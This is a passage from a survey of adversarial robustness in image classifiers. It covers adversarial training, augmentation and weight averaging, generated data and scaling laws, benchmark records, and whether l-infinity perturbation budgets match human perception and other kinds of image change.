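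Clean accuracy also keeps rising on both training and test images, so a developer who watches only that measure would miss the increase in the network's adversarial risk.

Rice, Wong and Kolter studied this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020). Their main remedy was early stopping, in which the network is tested on held-out images during training and the version with the highest robust accuracy is kept. According to *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), early stopping alone brought gains similar to those of TRADES. Rice and colleagues also tried augmentation. Cutout and Mixup slowed the decline in robust accuracy, but neither raised the peak, so they added nothing to early stopping. Gowal and others reached the same conclusion in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial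 Examples* (2020), as did a third group.

Robust overfitting disappeared when Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 real images from a larger collection, which a classifier had labeled. A shortage of data therefore seemed to cause the overfitting, so it was odd that augmentation, the usual substitute for more data, had not helped.

### Averaging the weights

Rebuffi and colleagues made augmentation work by combining it with weight averaging. Alongside the parameters θ that training updates, the program keeps a running average θ′ and tests the network with the averaged values. After each step it computes

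θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ.

With their usual setting of τ = 0.999, about 63% of the average comes from the last 1,000 steps. They used batches of 512 images, so 1,000 steps amount to roughly ten passes over the CIFAR-10 training set.

In their main experiments, they used TRADES to train a WRN-28-10, a wide residual network with 36 million parameters, for 400 passes over the training data with perturbations of up to 8/255. They trained two networks for each setting, applied early stopping and kept the network that did better on 1,024 held-out images. The final test combined two gradient attacks from AutoAttack with a third that targets each wrong class. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

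| Augmentation | Without averaging | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27% | 49.74% |
| Padding and cropping | 53.66% | 54.44% |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.50% |

(The 52.5% is not a figure from the paper. It follows from a statement that a pair of CutMix networks reached 56.35%, which was 3.82 points more than one alone.)

The largest gain comes from padding and cropping, the simplest method, which adds a four-pixel border to the image and cuts out a random 32-by-32 square. This moves the object by at most four pixels in each direction, so only 81 crops are possible. Cropping raised robust accuracy by 11.4 points without averaging and by 4.7 points with it. Even the smaller gain exceeds the 3.1-point difference between CutMix and cropping.

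The earlier papers used cropping as their baseline and found that newer methods gave no further improvement. They did not show that augmentation in general was useless. The table matches their finding for training without averaging, where CutMix was about a point worse than cropping.

CutMix with averaging also gave higher robust accuracy than cropping with averaging on other networks, but it lowered the clean accuracy of the smaller ones. A ResNet-18 gained 1.8 points of robust accuracy and lost 2.6 points of clean accuracy. The largest network, a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters, gained 2.9 points of robust accuracy, reaching 60.07%, and 1.2 points of clean accuracy. Small networks probably lack the capacity to fit images that are both patched together and adversarially perturbed.

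The gain was 2.6 points on CIFAR-100 with the largest network and 2.0 on Tiny ImageNet with the WRN-28-10. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, it was 0.5. Rebuffi and colleagues expected this smaller gain because SVHN images often show several digits, which makes CutMix a poor fit. The method also improved robustness to l2 attacks with a budget of 128/255, by 3.6 points for the WRN-28-10 and 2.2 for the WRN-70-16.

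These results reverse the ranking from ordinary training, where adding CutMix to crops and flips slightly raised the risk at 2/255. An augmentation method's results in ordinary training are therefore a poor guide to its value in adversarial training.

### Why averaging helps

Rebuffi and colleagues explain the benefit of weight averaging by comparing it to a vote. Combining several networks works best if they are equally good but make different mistakes. Three snapshots from different times in a single CutMix run had about the same robust accuracy, but each failed on an average of 888 test images, out of 10,000, that the other two got right. Averaging their weights should combine their strengths.

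Robust overfitting makes weight averaging less effective because later snapshots are worse than earlier ones. The best value of τ fits this explanation. For CutMix, averaging over a longer period always helped. Cropping suffers from robust overfitting, and its best value was τ = 0.9925, which averages over only about 130 steps. Longer averages included too many degraded snapshots.

They also averaged the predictions of pairs of separately trained networks. The CutMix pair gained 3.8 points over a single network, while the cropping pair reached 55.69%, which the paper compares with 54.44% for one network. That comparison is uneven because the 54.44% score includes weight averaging and the CutMix baseline evidently does not. The cropping pair gained 2.0 points over the 53.66% scored without weight averaging. CutMix networks still appear to differ more usefully from one another, but by less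 than the paper suggests.

Why averaging weights should work like averaging predictions remains unexplained. The two are the same if the network's output is a linear function of its weights. Rebuffi and colleagues note that adversarially trained networks tend to be locally linear, but they cite Qin and colleagues, whose work concerns linearity in the *image*. Snapshots from nearby steps have similar weights, so averaging them may well approximate averaging their predictions, but linearity in the image doesn't establish this.

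The second is the top row of the table, which shows the network trained without any augmentation. On this account, averaging should help least when overfitting is worst, and this network presumably overfits the most. Yet averaging gave it 7.5 points, the largest gain of the three. Averaging must therefore do something besides combining equally good snapshots, perhaps smoothing out the noise in individual updates.

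### Why patches do better than blends

With averaging, Mixup improved on cropping by only 0.9 points. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because each setting had two training runs and the test set has a standard error of 0.5 points. The theory of Mixup as a gradient penalty did not settle whether Mixup would help adversarial training against multi-step attacks, and these results suggest that it helps slightly at best.

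Mixup stopped robust overfitting but caused underfitting, where the network can't fit even its training images well. The mixing ratio comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution, where a small α makes most blends nearly pure. Robust accuracy fell steadily as α rose, so mixup worked better when it changed the images less. The best setting with averaging was α = 0.2, at which about two-thirds of the blends contain less than 10% of one of the two images.

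Cutout and CutMix worked best with large changes, with the best patch 20 pixels wide, or 39% of the image. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that the difference from blending lies in low-level features such as edges and fine texture. A blend overlays the edges of two images everywhere, while a patch leaves both images intact except along the seam. They support this by reporting that Posterize (which reduces the number of colour levels) and Invert (which produces a photographic negative) also harmed robustness. However, Invert leaves every edge in place, so the explanation holds only if colour is also a low-level feature.

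### Gains without averaging

Li and Spratling showed in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) that augmentation can help without weight averaging. They describe augmentations by their hardness, which is how much more difficult the augmented images are for an adversarially trained network, and their diversity, which is how much the images vary. More diversity generally improved both clean and robust accuracy. More hardness raised robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy, up to a limit beyond which both fell.

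This gives a simple reason for the earlier failures. Methods tuned for ordinary training could easily be too hard for a network that also has to withstand an attack on every image. Mixup's decline as α rises fits the same pattern. Li and Spratling designed Cropshift, a more varied form of cropping, and built a full augmentation scheme of moderate hardness around it. The scheme alone reduced robust overfitting and improved robust accuracy, and averaging the weights improved the results further.

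The right augmentation hardness depends on the network and the stage of training, so a fixed scheme is a compromise. AROID, a later method from the same line of work, falls between ordinary augmentation and the attack itself. It trains a second model to choose the augmentation for each image during adversarial training. The second model's objective favors augmented images that are vulnerable to attack, but it also encourages variety and limits how far the images move from the original data.

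### Generated images

Crops and patches only rearrange existing images. In the March preprint *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) asked whether a generative model could add more variety. The best CIFAR-10 network at the time had 65.87% robust accuracy with extra real images and 57.14% without them. The generative models learned only from the original training set, so any gain had to come from better use of the same data.

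Of the three kinds of generator compared, a diffusion model gave the most useful images. Generated images raised robust accuracy from 57.14% to 63.58%, while CutMix raised it to 60.07%. Adding CutMix to the generated images gave 64.20%, only 0.6 points more than generated images alone, so the two seem to remedy much the same shortage. Together they closed about four-fifths of the gap to the network trained with extra real images. The preprint later became two papers, and the one on generated images is *Improving Robustness Using Generated Data* (Gowal and others, 2021).

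By contrast, Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues found that diffusion images alone left the risk under attack about the same in ordinary training, probably because such training does not discourage classifiers from using fragile patterns.

Better generators increased robust accuracy further. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Zekai Wang and others, 2023) reports 70.69% on CIFAR-10 with a WRN-70-16. By then, researchers had used as many as 50 million generated images, a thousand for every real one in the training set.

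### Scaling laws

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained hundreds of networks to find out how far this approach can go. They used eight network sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, and up to 100 million generated images. They measured the quality of their image generators by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. The generators' FIDs ranged from 1.65 to 35.54.

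One of their formulas for the test loss is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is a floor that remains even if both are infinite. B and E depend on the quality of the images, so poor images raise the floor and no quantity of them can lower it. The formula also predicted the results for two generators that they had left out of the fit.

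According to the fitted exponents, when the images are good, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate as the computing budget increases. A budget 100 times as large should be spent on about nine times as many parameters and eleven times as many images. By this standard, the 2023 record-holder was too large for its dataset. A network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, trained with the same amount of computation on more images, reached 71.59%.

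Their best network, a WRN-94-16, reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. It was trained on 500 million samples, drawn from 300 million different generated images and a smaller share of real ones. Another network reached 71.7%, a point above the previous record, after training only on images from a generator that had learned from the real ones.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect training images. Some of the remaining error may come from the test itself, because Bartoldson and colleagues found that people also mislabel about 10% of the attacked images. Getting close to the plateau would require about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network needed. They estimated that this would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of the time.

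An extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude deserves some caution. All the networks belong to one family, the only dataset is CIFAR-10, and different versions of the formula give different floors (0.48 and 0.52 for perfect images). The conclusion that scale alone won't soon solve the problem is safer than the exact figures, since even with a large error in the exponent, the required compute would still be infeasible. The law also describes only one training method, and a better method would have a different curve.

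Generated images also help networks with provable robustness. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks that limit how fast their output can change, reports gains of up to 8 percentage points in certified accuracy. It also cites a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5%. If each gain requires doubling the data, this approach also becomes impractical before long.

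### Training methods from AI agents

If progress depends on better algorithms, AI systems might help find them. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives language-model agents 140 research tasks, one of which is to improve l-infinity adversarial training. The agent may rewrite the loss and the training attack, while the networks, the optimiser and the final test attacks stay fixed. The submission has to work on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Human baselines include PGD training, TRADES and two later methods.

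The agents mostly recombined known ideas. GPT-5.4 wrote an attack that raises the usual loss and shrinks the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class, then gave more weight in training to images with a small margin. An expert reviewer considered this the most distinctive of the five submissions. Qwen 3.6 Plus modified TRADES to give more weight to images on which the network was least confident under attack. Its method did best of the five on both CIFAR datasets and worst on MNIST, so testing on a single dataset would have been misleading.

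Lyu and colleagues give combined scores for the eight tasks on trustworthy learning, which also cover attacks, privacy and data poisoning. The best agent, GPT-5.4, scored 39.4, against 45.6 for the best human methods. The experiment used models from early 2026 and allowed each agent only three test runs per task, so current models with more time would probably do better.

The task provides little evidence about augmentation because agents were not allowed to change the code that loads the training images. In a separate task in the benchmark, agents design an augmentation scheme, but for ordinary classification accuracy. Neither task covers the combination of augmentation and adversarial training, which produced most of the recent gains in robust accuracy.

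### The present records

*VanillaBench*, from July 2026, compares all 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench rankings with ordinary models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy at radius 8/255, so its risk under attack is 24.72%. On ImageNet, the best model has 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy at radius 4/255. CIFAR-100 is much harder, and the best robust accuracy on it is 44.78% at radius 8/255.

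All three record-setting networks use MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network's internal features after training. The CIFAR-10 network has the same WRN-94-16 design as Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, so its 1.6-point lead probably comes more from MeanSparse than from any new form of augmentation.

Sources differ on who holds the CIFAR-10 record. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June 2026, lists Bartoldson and colleagues' network as first on RobustBench, and *Lipschitz Thinking*, from October, still calls its 74% the state of the art. Whichever view is right, the catalogued record has risen by less than two points since Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 paper. However, the newest model in RobustBench dates from that year, so the ranking could be missing later progress.

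### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks rarely report how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* supplies that comparison. It uses a published accuracy for exactly the same architecture for about half of the models, and substitutes a related architecture for nearly all the others. The last two columns show how many percentage points of clean accuracy the robust models lose on average.

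| Test | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Loss, all matches | Loss, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8/255 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 | 8.52 |

For CIFAR-100, the exact matches are more reliable because the stand-ins seem to contain an error. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has 75.13% clean accuracy, which *VanillaBench* puts 20.21 points below its stand-in. The stand-in's accuracy would then be 95.34%, the same figure given for that architecture on CIFAR-10. Only ten models have exact matches on CIFAR-100, so even the loss of about 14 points is a rough estimate.

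The averages include many older models, and the loss in clean accuracy has been shrinking. Robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 86.99% clean accuracy in 2019 and 91.42% in 2024. The current record-holder is 5.9 points below the best ordinary model of any architecture. The comparison with matched ordinary networks may still understate the loss, since some robust models trained on extra data and most of the ordinary networks probably did not.

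Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an attacker perturbs a share q of the images, and an ordinary network fails on all of these, as it nearly does at 8/255. If the robust network loses c points of clean accuracy and has robust accuracy r, it makes fewer errors overall once

q > c / (c + r).

For the average robust CIFAR-10 model, with c = 7.59 and r = 53.44, the break-even point is reached when about 12% of images are attacked. For the record-holder, compared with the best ordinary model, it is about 7%. The break-even point is lower if errors under attack do more harm than ordinary ones. It could be much higher if attackers use changes outside the l-infinity ball, because r then no longer describes the robust network's accuracy on the attacked images.

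## Whether the l-infinity ball contains the changes that matter

The break-even calculation assumes that attackers stay inside the l-infinity ball and that no change inside the ball alters the true label. Both assumptions can fail, because the ball leaves out some changes that people would hardly notice and can include changes that turn one object into another. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argue that closeness in Lp-norms is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

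### Images that look alike but lie far apart

To show that closeness isn't necessary, Sharif and colleagues point to two 32-by-32-pixel pictures that another group had slightly rotated and shifted. A network classified the dog as a cat and the horse as a truck, though people still see a dog and a horse. In each picture, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed, and the largest change was at least 0.87 of the full range, almost 28 times the budget of 8/255. Even a small shift can change values this much, because bright pixels replace dark ones wherever a sharp edge moves.

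Changing an image's colours can also move it outside the ball while leaving the object recognisable. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) cites an attack that shifted the hue and saturation of CIFAR-10 images but kept their brightness, which reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to below 10%.

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured how large a perturbation must be before people notice it. Participants looked at a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation until they could just see it. The analysis covers the 42 of 68 participants who passed every attention check. On the cat, the median threshold was 35 units for a rectangle of 96 pixels and 12 units for a square of 10,201 pixels. If people judged images by the l-infinity norm, the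 threshold would be the same for every kind of perturbation.

No other pixel norm matches what people notice either, because pixel norms ignore the position of a change. Participants noticed a change to 288 red values at a median of 37 units when those values were around the cat's eyes, and at a median of 62 units when they were scattered over the picture.

The same data allow a rough check on the customary ImageNet budget of 4/255. The median participant noticed FGSM noise on the panda when the changes added up to 1,068,581 units over 268,203 values, or about 4 units per value. So perturbations at the edge of the budget are sometimes visible, at least to someone who watches them grow. But noticing noise on a panda is very different from mistaking it for another animal, and adversarial risk only requires that the true label stays the same.

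### Small changes that alter the object

Sharif and colleagues tested whether closeness between two images is enough for people to classify them the same way. They asked 399 people online to sort images into ten categories. One group saw unaltered images, another saw ordinary adversarial examples, and a third saw images altered to mislead both people and the network while staying within thresholds from earlier papers. On handwritten digits, changing about 4% of the pixels reduced people's accuracy to 3%. That test limited how many pixels could change, but not how much each one could change. Sharif and colleagues stress that published adversarial examples may still be imperceptible. The norms allow changes that alter an image's label, but an attack on a network need not make such changes.

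Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues studied such label changes in detail in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). Most adversarial examples exploit excessive sensitivity, where the classifier's answer changes even though the object is the same. The opposite fault is excessive invariance, where the classifier keeps its answer after the object has changed. The standard test counts this unchanged answer as a success because it compares the answer with the original label.

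The experiment used MNIST because it was the only dataset on which networks resisted large perturbations. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched images of a different digit, rotating and shifting them slightly to line them up with the original, and used the closest match to build a perturbation within the l-infinity limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the same limit. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered.

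A perturbation counted as successful if at least 70% of the judges agreed on a new label. At a budget of 0.3, this happened for 21% of the program's images and 26% of the handmade ones. At 0.4, it happened for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones. The judges were reliable on ordinary digits, where they agreed unanimously on 98 out of 100.

Adversarial training made networks worse at following these changes. On the images that people had relabelled at a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with the people 33% of the time, while one trained with PGD at that budget never did. Agreement fell as the training budget grew, and even networks with training budgets below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary one. These percentages come from small sets of images, but several kinds of robust network showed the same pattern.

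Proving that a network is robust doesn't remove the problem. One network in the study was proven to return the original label for at least 87% of test digits under any perturbation of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 images at this budget, it returned the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people on only 63% of the images (the paper's introduction says 60%). It agreed with them on 12% of the handmade images. The proof is correct, but the original label is often wrong for the changed image.

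### Why excessive invariance goes unnoticed, and what augmentation adds

An overly invariant network can still score well on ordinary test images. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a small model in which the true class z is −1 or +1. Two of the features are

x₁ = z/2, and x₂ = z with high probability.

The first feature defines the class, so a perturbation of more than 1/2 can change the true class. The second feature, x₂, is almost unrelated to the class outside the dataset, but it predicts the class well within it because the people who built the dataset left out unusual examples. Reversing x₂ takes a perturbation of at least 1. A classifier that uses only x₂ therefore has high robust accuracy at a budget of 0.99, even though an attacker can change the true class with a perturbation just over 1/2.

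MNIST seems to contain features like x₂. For example, the number of pixels brighter than half the range predicts 8s fairly well in MNIST, even under perturbations of 0.4, though it is presumably a poor predictor of 8s in general.

Augmentation can help by setting x₂ at random during training, so that only x₁ still predicts the class. Tramèr and colleagues tried a version of this on MNIST, with an attack that rotated and shifted each digit slightly before adding the l-infinity perturbation. Networks trained against this combined attack agreed with people more often. High robust accuracy against it also became harder to reach as the budget grew, as it should when some original labels are no longer correct. But networks trained with large budgets still agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did.

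The MNIST budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 are about ten times as large as 8/255, so these rates don't apply directly to photographs. But Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence of label changes at smaller budgets. Perturbations of 32/255 can turn one CIFAR-10 class into another, and Sharif and colleagues reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of 25/255. On ImageNet, a perturbation of 16/255 can make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, while random noise of the same size changes nothing important.

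### Human accuracy at 8/255

Bartoldson and colleagues examined the customary CIFAR-10 budget. Under AutoAttack, their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions of those images, and the three people then classified the originals. If people would classify the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the plateau near 90% that the group's scaling laws predict for networks. The same calculation gives 85.31% for GPT-4.

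The attack accounts for only part of this human shortfall. An average of 90.46% means that people classified about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues report that this is 25% below human accuracy on the originals. People therefore misclassified about 11% of the originals if the 25% is a difference in percentage points, or about 15% if it is a proportion. Errors at that rate account for three or four of the missing 9.5 points, so the attack accounts for about six.

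The estimate could also overstate how robust people are. AutoAttack searched for perturbations that fool the network, and a search aimed at human vision might find many more that change what people see. The panel was very small, with three members from one research team.

Bartoldson and colleagues separated faulty images from failures of the network by calling an attacked image valid if two of the four judges classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the judges chose the same wrong class as the network, so the attack had in effect changed the object shown. The others showed no clear object.

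The target at 8/255 should therefore be to match people on images that still show the original object, rather than to reach 100% robust accuracy. To reach 100%, a network would have to keep answering "horse" after the attack had made the horse look like something else. Excluding the 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. These figures are approximate because nobody checked whether the 7,371 images that the network got right were valid.

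Most of the failures remain after the correction. At least some of the judges could still recognise the other 1,902 images, which make up 19% of the test set. But invalid images may matter more as networks improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. Their preliminary results also suggest that the attacks used during adversarial training create invalid images, which would teach a network some wrong labels.

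### Transfer to other attacks

Even if every image in the ball kept its label, a high score might say little about attacks outside it. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, tested this with ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes. They used l-infinity attacks, l2 attacks and three other kinds:

- l1 attacks, which limit the sum of all changes.
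- JPEG attacks, which limit the largest change to the numbers that JPEG compression uses to describe the image.
- Elastic attacks, which shift pixels smoothly, as if someone had printed the picture on rubber and stretched it.

Each of the five kinds of attack came in six or seven sizes, for 32 attacks in all. The researchers trained networks against every kind at a range of sizes and then tested each network against all 32.

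Training against large elastic deformations generally improved accuracy under them but reduced it under all the other kinds of attack. Networks trained against l2 attacks were slightly less accurate under l-infinity attacks than networks trained against l-infinity attacks, but more accurate under the other four kinds. A developer who chose between the two by accuracy under l-infinity attacks alone would pick the network that is weaker against most of the attacks.

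Such comparisons depend on the sizes tested, because any attack looks powerful if the test includes mostly large versions of it. Kang and colleagues chose the smallest size of each attack so that training against it reduced accuracy only slightly, and the largest so that it either greatly reduced accuracy or confused people. The advantage of l2 training held at every size where l-infinity training helped. However, Kang and colleagues used only targeted attacks, which are easier to resist.

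*Adversarial examples and where to find them* is more favourable to l-infinity training. It uses curves of risk against budget and reports that this training is surprisingly effective at improving robustness in other norms. This finding is compatible with Kang and colleagues' results, since l-infinity training can help against l2 and l1 attacks even if l2 training helps more. The finding is weaker evidence about rotations or deformations, which no small norm ball contains.

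An attacker who can choose among several methods is a harder test still. Talluri describes MultiRobustBench, a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. When each model was scored on its worst attack, accuracy fell below random guessing. In Talluri's own tests of leading CIFAR-10 models, average and worst-case robustness over several norms differed by 23.5 points. Some gap is inevitable, but one this large would matter to anyone who relied on the average. The exact figure deserves caution because it comes from one researcher's own framework.

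### Corruptions, calibration and unfamiliar images

Most of the damage that images suffer in ordinary use comes from weather, cameras and compression. Hendrycks and colleagues tested the networks from their PixMix comparison on such damage, and on three other aspects of safety:

- Corruption error is the average error on 15 kinds of damage, such as fog and motion blur, at five levels of severity.
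- The flip rate is how often the prediction changes between neighbouring frames as an image gradually changes, for example by zooming or brightening.
- Calibration error measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated classifier is right on 70% of the images for which its confidence is 70%.
- The anomaly score is the probability that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%.

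The table gives the results for CIFAR-100 in per cent. High values are good for the anomaly score and bad for everything else.

| Training | Corruption error | Flip rate | Calibration error | Anomaly score | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50.0 | 10.7 | 31.2 | 77.7 | 96.8 |
| Cutout | 51.5 | 11.9 | 31.1 | 74.3 | 98.5 |
| Mixup | 48.0 | 9.5 | 13.0 | 71.7 | 97.4 |
| CutMix | 51.5 | 12.0 | 29.3 | 74.4 | 97.0 |
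| AutoAugment | 47.0 | 11.2 | 24.9 | 80.4 | 98.1 |
| AugMix | 35.4 | 6.5 | 18.8 | 84.9 | 95.6 |
| PixMix | 30.5 | 5.7 | 8.1 | 89.3 | 92.9 |

PixMix has the best result in every column, but the size of its lead varies widely. It lowered corruption error by 19.5 points, from 50.0% to 30.5%, while error under attack stayed at 92.9%. A developer who looked only at error under attack would see a network that almost always fails and might miss the large improvement on corruptions.

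Further down the table, the methods rank differently on different measures, so no single measure can replace the others. AutoAugment has the third-lowest corruption error but the second-highest error under attack. Mixup more than halves the calibration error and slightly reduces corruption error, but it has the worst anomaly score and does worse than the baseline under attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues tried eight sets of pictures for PixMix to mix in, and every set reduced corruption error from the baseline's 50.0% to between 30.3% and 37.3%. Error under attack ranged from 91.5% to 98.2%, lower than the baseline's with some sets and higher with others. With a set of simple black-and-white fractals, corruption error fell by 16 points while error under attack rose by more than a point.

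On ImageNet, where none of the networks resisted the l-infinity attack, PixMix still lowered the corruption score from 78.2 to 65.8 and reduced the error on paintings, cartoons and other renditions from 63.8% to 60.1%. But these networks had ordinary training and little l-infinity robustness to lose. These results show that corruption error can improve without l-infinity robustness, but not what happens when l-infinity robustness is high.

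Hendrycks and colleagues cite *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin and others, 2019), which showed that adversarial training can substantially reduce robustness to certain corruptions. Fourier analysis separates slow variations across an image from fast ones between neighbouring pixels. Noise consists largely of fast variations, while fog consists mostly of slow ones. A network that learns to ignore small, fast changes may rely more on slow ones, which would make it more vulnerable to fog.

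A larger study, *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), covers out-of-distribution detection, which means recognizing that an image belongs to none of a network's classes. It tested 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, using 21 detection methods and eight sets of unfamiliar images. Detection improved with clean accuracy up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the standard network. Most of the networks below that level had adversarial training, which narrows the gaps between logits. Adversarially trained networks with low clean accuracy therefore tended to be worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

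Above 76.19% accuracy, detection got slightly worse as accuracy rose, though the rank correlation was only −0.08. Krumpl and colleagues found that strong regularisation, including Mixup and CutMix, narrows the range of the highest logits and makes familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. This fits the low anomaly scores of both methods on CIFAR-100. The pairing of network and detector explained 21% of the variation in scores, far more than the choice of either one alone, so a developer has to test the detector with the network it will monitor.

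### Comparisons across many models

Two recent studies compared models of many designs. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, by Hoak, Li and McDaniel, examined whether models that process images more like people do are harder to attack. They ran AutoAttack on 144 ImageNet models and compared the results with the models' scores on 105 benchmarks of three kinds. Neural benchmarks compare a model's internal activity with recordings from brains, behavioural benchmarks compare its answers with people's, and engineering benchmarks measure accuracy on tasks such as classifying corrupted images. The table shows how much of the variation in robust accuracy was explained by the average score on each kind of benchmark.

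| l-infinity budget | Neural | Behavioural | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25/255 | 9.4% | 5.7% | 19.4% |
| 0.5/255 | 4.0% | 0.2% | 7.4% |
| 1/255 | 2.9% | 0.0% | 2.3% |

The engineering average, which includes corruption tests, was the best predictor of robust accuracy at the smallest budget, but it explained only about 20% of the variation. At 1/255, none of the three averages had a statistically significant relationship with robust accuracy. A floor effect may explain part of this decline in predictive power.

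Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better. Models tended to be more robust if they recognised objects by shape instead of texture, or if their responses to textures were more like those of the visual system. With 105 benchmarks and three budgets, a few fairly high correlations would appear by chance, so these results are promising but not established. Even if the correlations hold across models, they don't show that training a network to rely on shape would make it robust.

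Zimmerli and colleagues left the norm out altogether. They tested 36 models, whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, on six categories of change: random perturbations, two types of geometric mask, added objects, common corruptions and artistic renditions. The attacker has no access to the model, so the tests resemble a set of fixed distortions more than a worst-case search. The measure is the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a change causes the model to misclassify. Averaged over the six categories, it followed

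success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images).

A tenfold increase in data is associated with a drop of about three points, and the full increase from 1.2 million to 22 billion images with a drop of 13.5 points. A tenfold increase in model size is associated with a drop of 13.4 points. Larger models were usually trained on more data, so these simple fits can't separate the two effects.

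Data quality also seemed to matter. The best model, DINOv2-G, was trained on a carefully selected dataset and had a success rate of 10.3%. SigLIP models came close but were trained on about 155 times as much data. Data quality also affects the l-infinity scaling laws, so better data may help with both kinds of robustness.

Zimmerli and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 networks on images with geometric masks. The resulting robustness carried over to masks with a different structure but not to masks in different colours, so robustness can fail to transfer even between two versions of the same attack. Six human participants each classified more than 93% of the images correctly at every difficulty level, including images with masks that were about half opaque.

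The study did not measure l-infinity robustness, so we can't tell from it whether the same models would lead both rankings. Zimmerli and colleagues cite work in which larger ImageNet models generally had higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Larger models may therefore score higher on both measures, and a correlation between the two scores across models of different sizes would not mean that one kind of robustness causes the other.

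### The case for the norm

The l-infinity test is still precise and easy to reproduce. A dataset and a budget determine which images an attacker may use, so everyone who checks whether a perturbation is allowed gets the same answer. Tests of what people see are much slower. Tramèr and colleagues needed 40 people to judge a few hundred altered digits, and each of the three people in the CIFAR-10 study had to classify 2,629 images twice to evaluate a single network.

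We probably can't build a perfect replacement for the l-infinity distance. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always agrees with people's labels is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Under such a distance, every picture of a cat would be closer to every other cat than to any dog. Keeping one labelled picture per class would then be enough to classify any new image perfectly, by giving it the label of the nearest picture. Testing a classifier with this distance would therefore require having already solved the task the classifier is being tested on.

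Approximate replacements also have faults. The structural similarity index (SSIM), for example, compares brightness, contrast and local structure. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (Hameed and György, 2021) used SSIM to limit attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. These attacks broke adversarially trained classifiers and produced better-looking images than a comparable attack. In the experiment by Sen and colleagues, however, neither SSIM nor distances between a network's internal features matched what people noticed. The closest match among the measures tested was another pixel norm, the l3 norm, and it was still far from exact.

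Another option is a learned measure such as LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how similar two images look to people. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that a defence built around LPIPS-bounded attacks could generalise well to attacks not seen in training. It also finds that imperceptible perturbations can often reverse the similarity rankings of such measures without changing people's rankings. A robustness test based on LPIPS would therefore have some of the same weakness it is meant to detect.

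The norm's other advantage is logical. Let B be the l-infinity ball and S the set of all changes available to some attacker. If S contains B, every failure in B is also a failure in S, so

risk over S ≥ risk over B.

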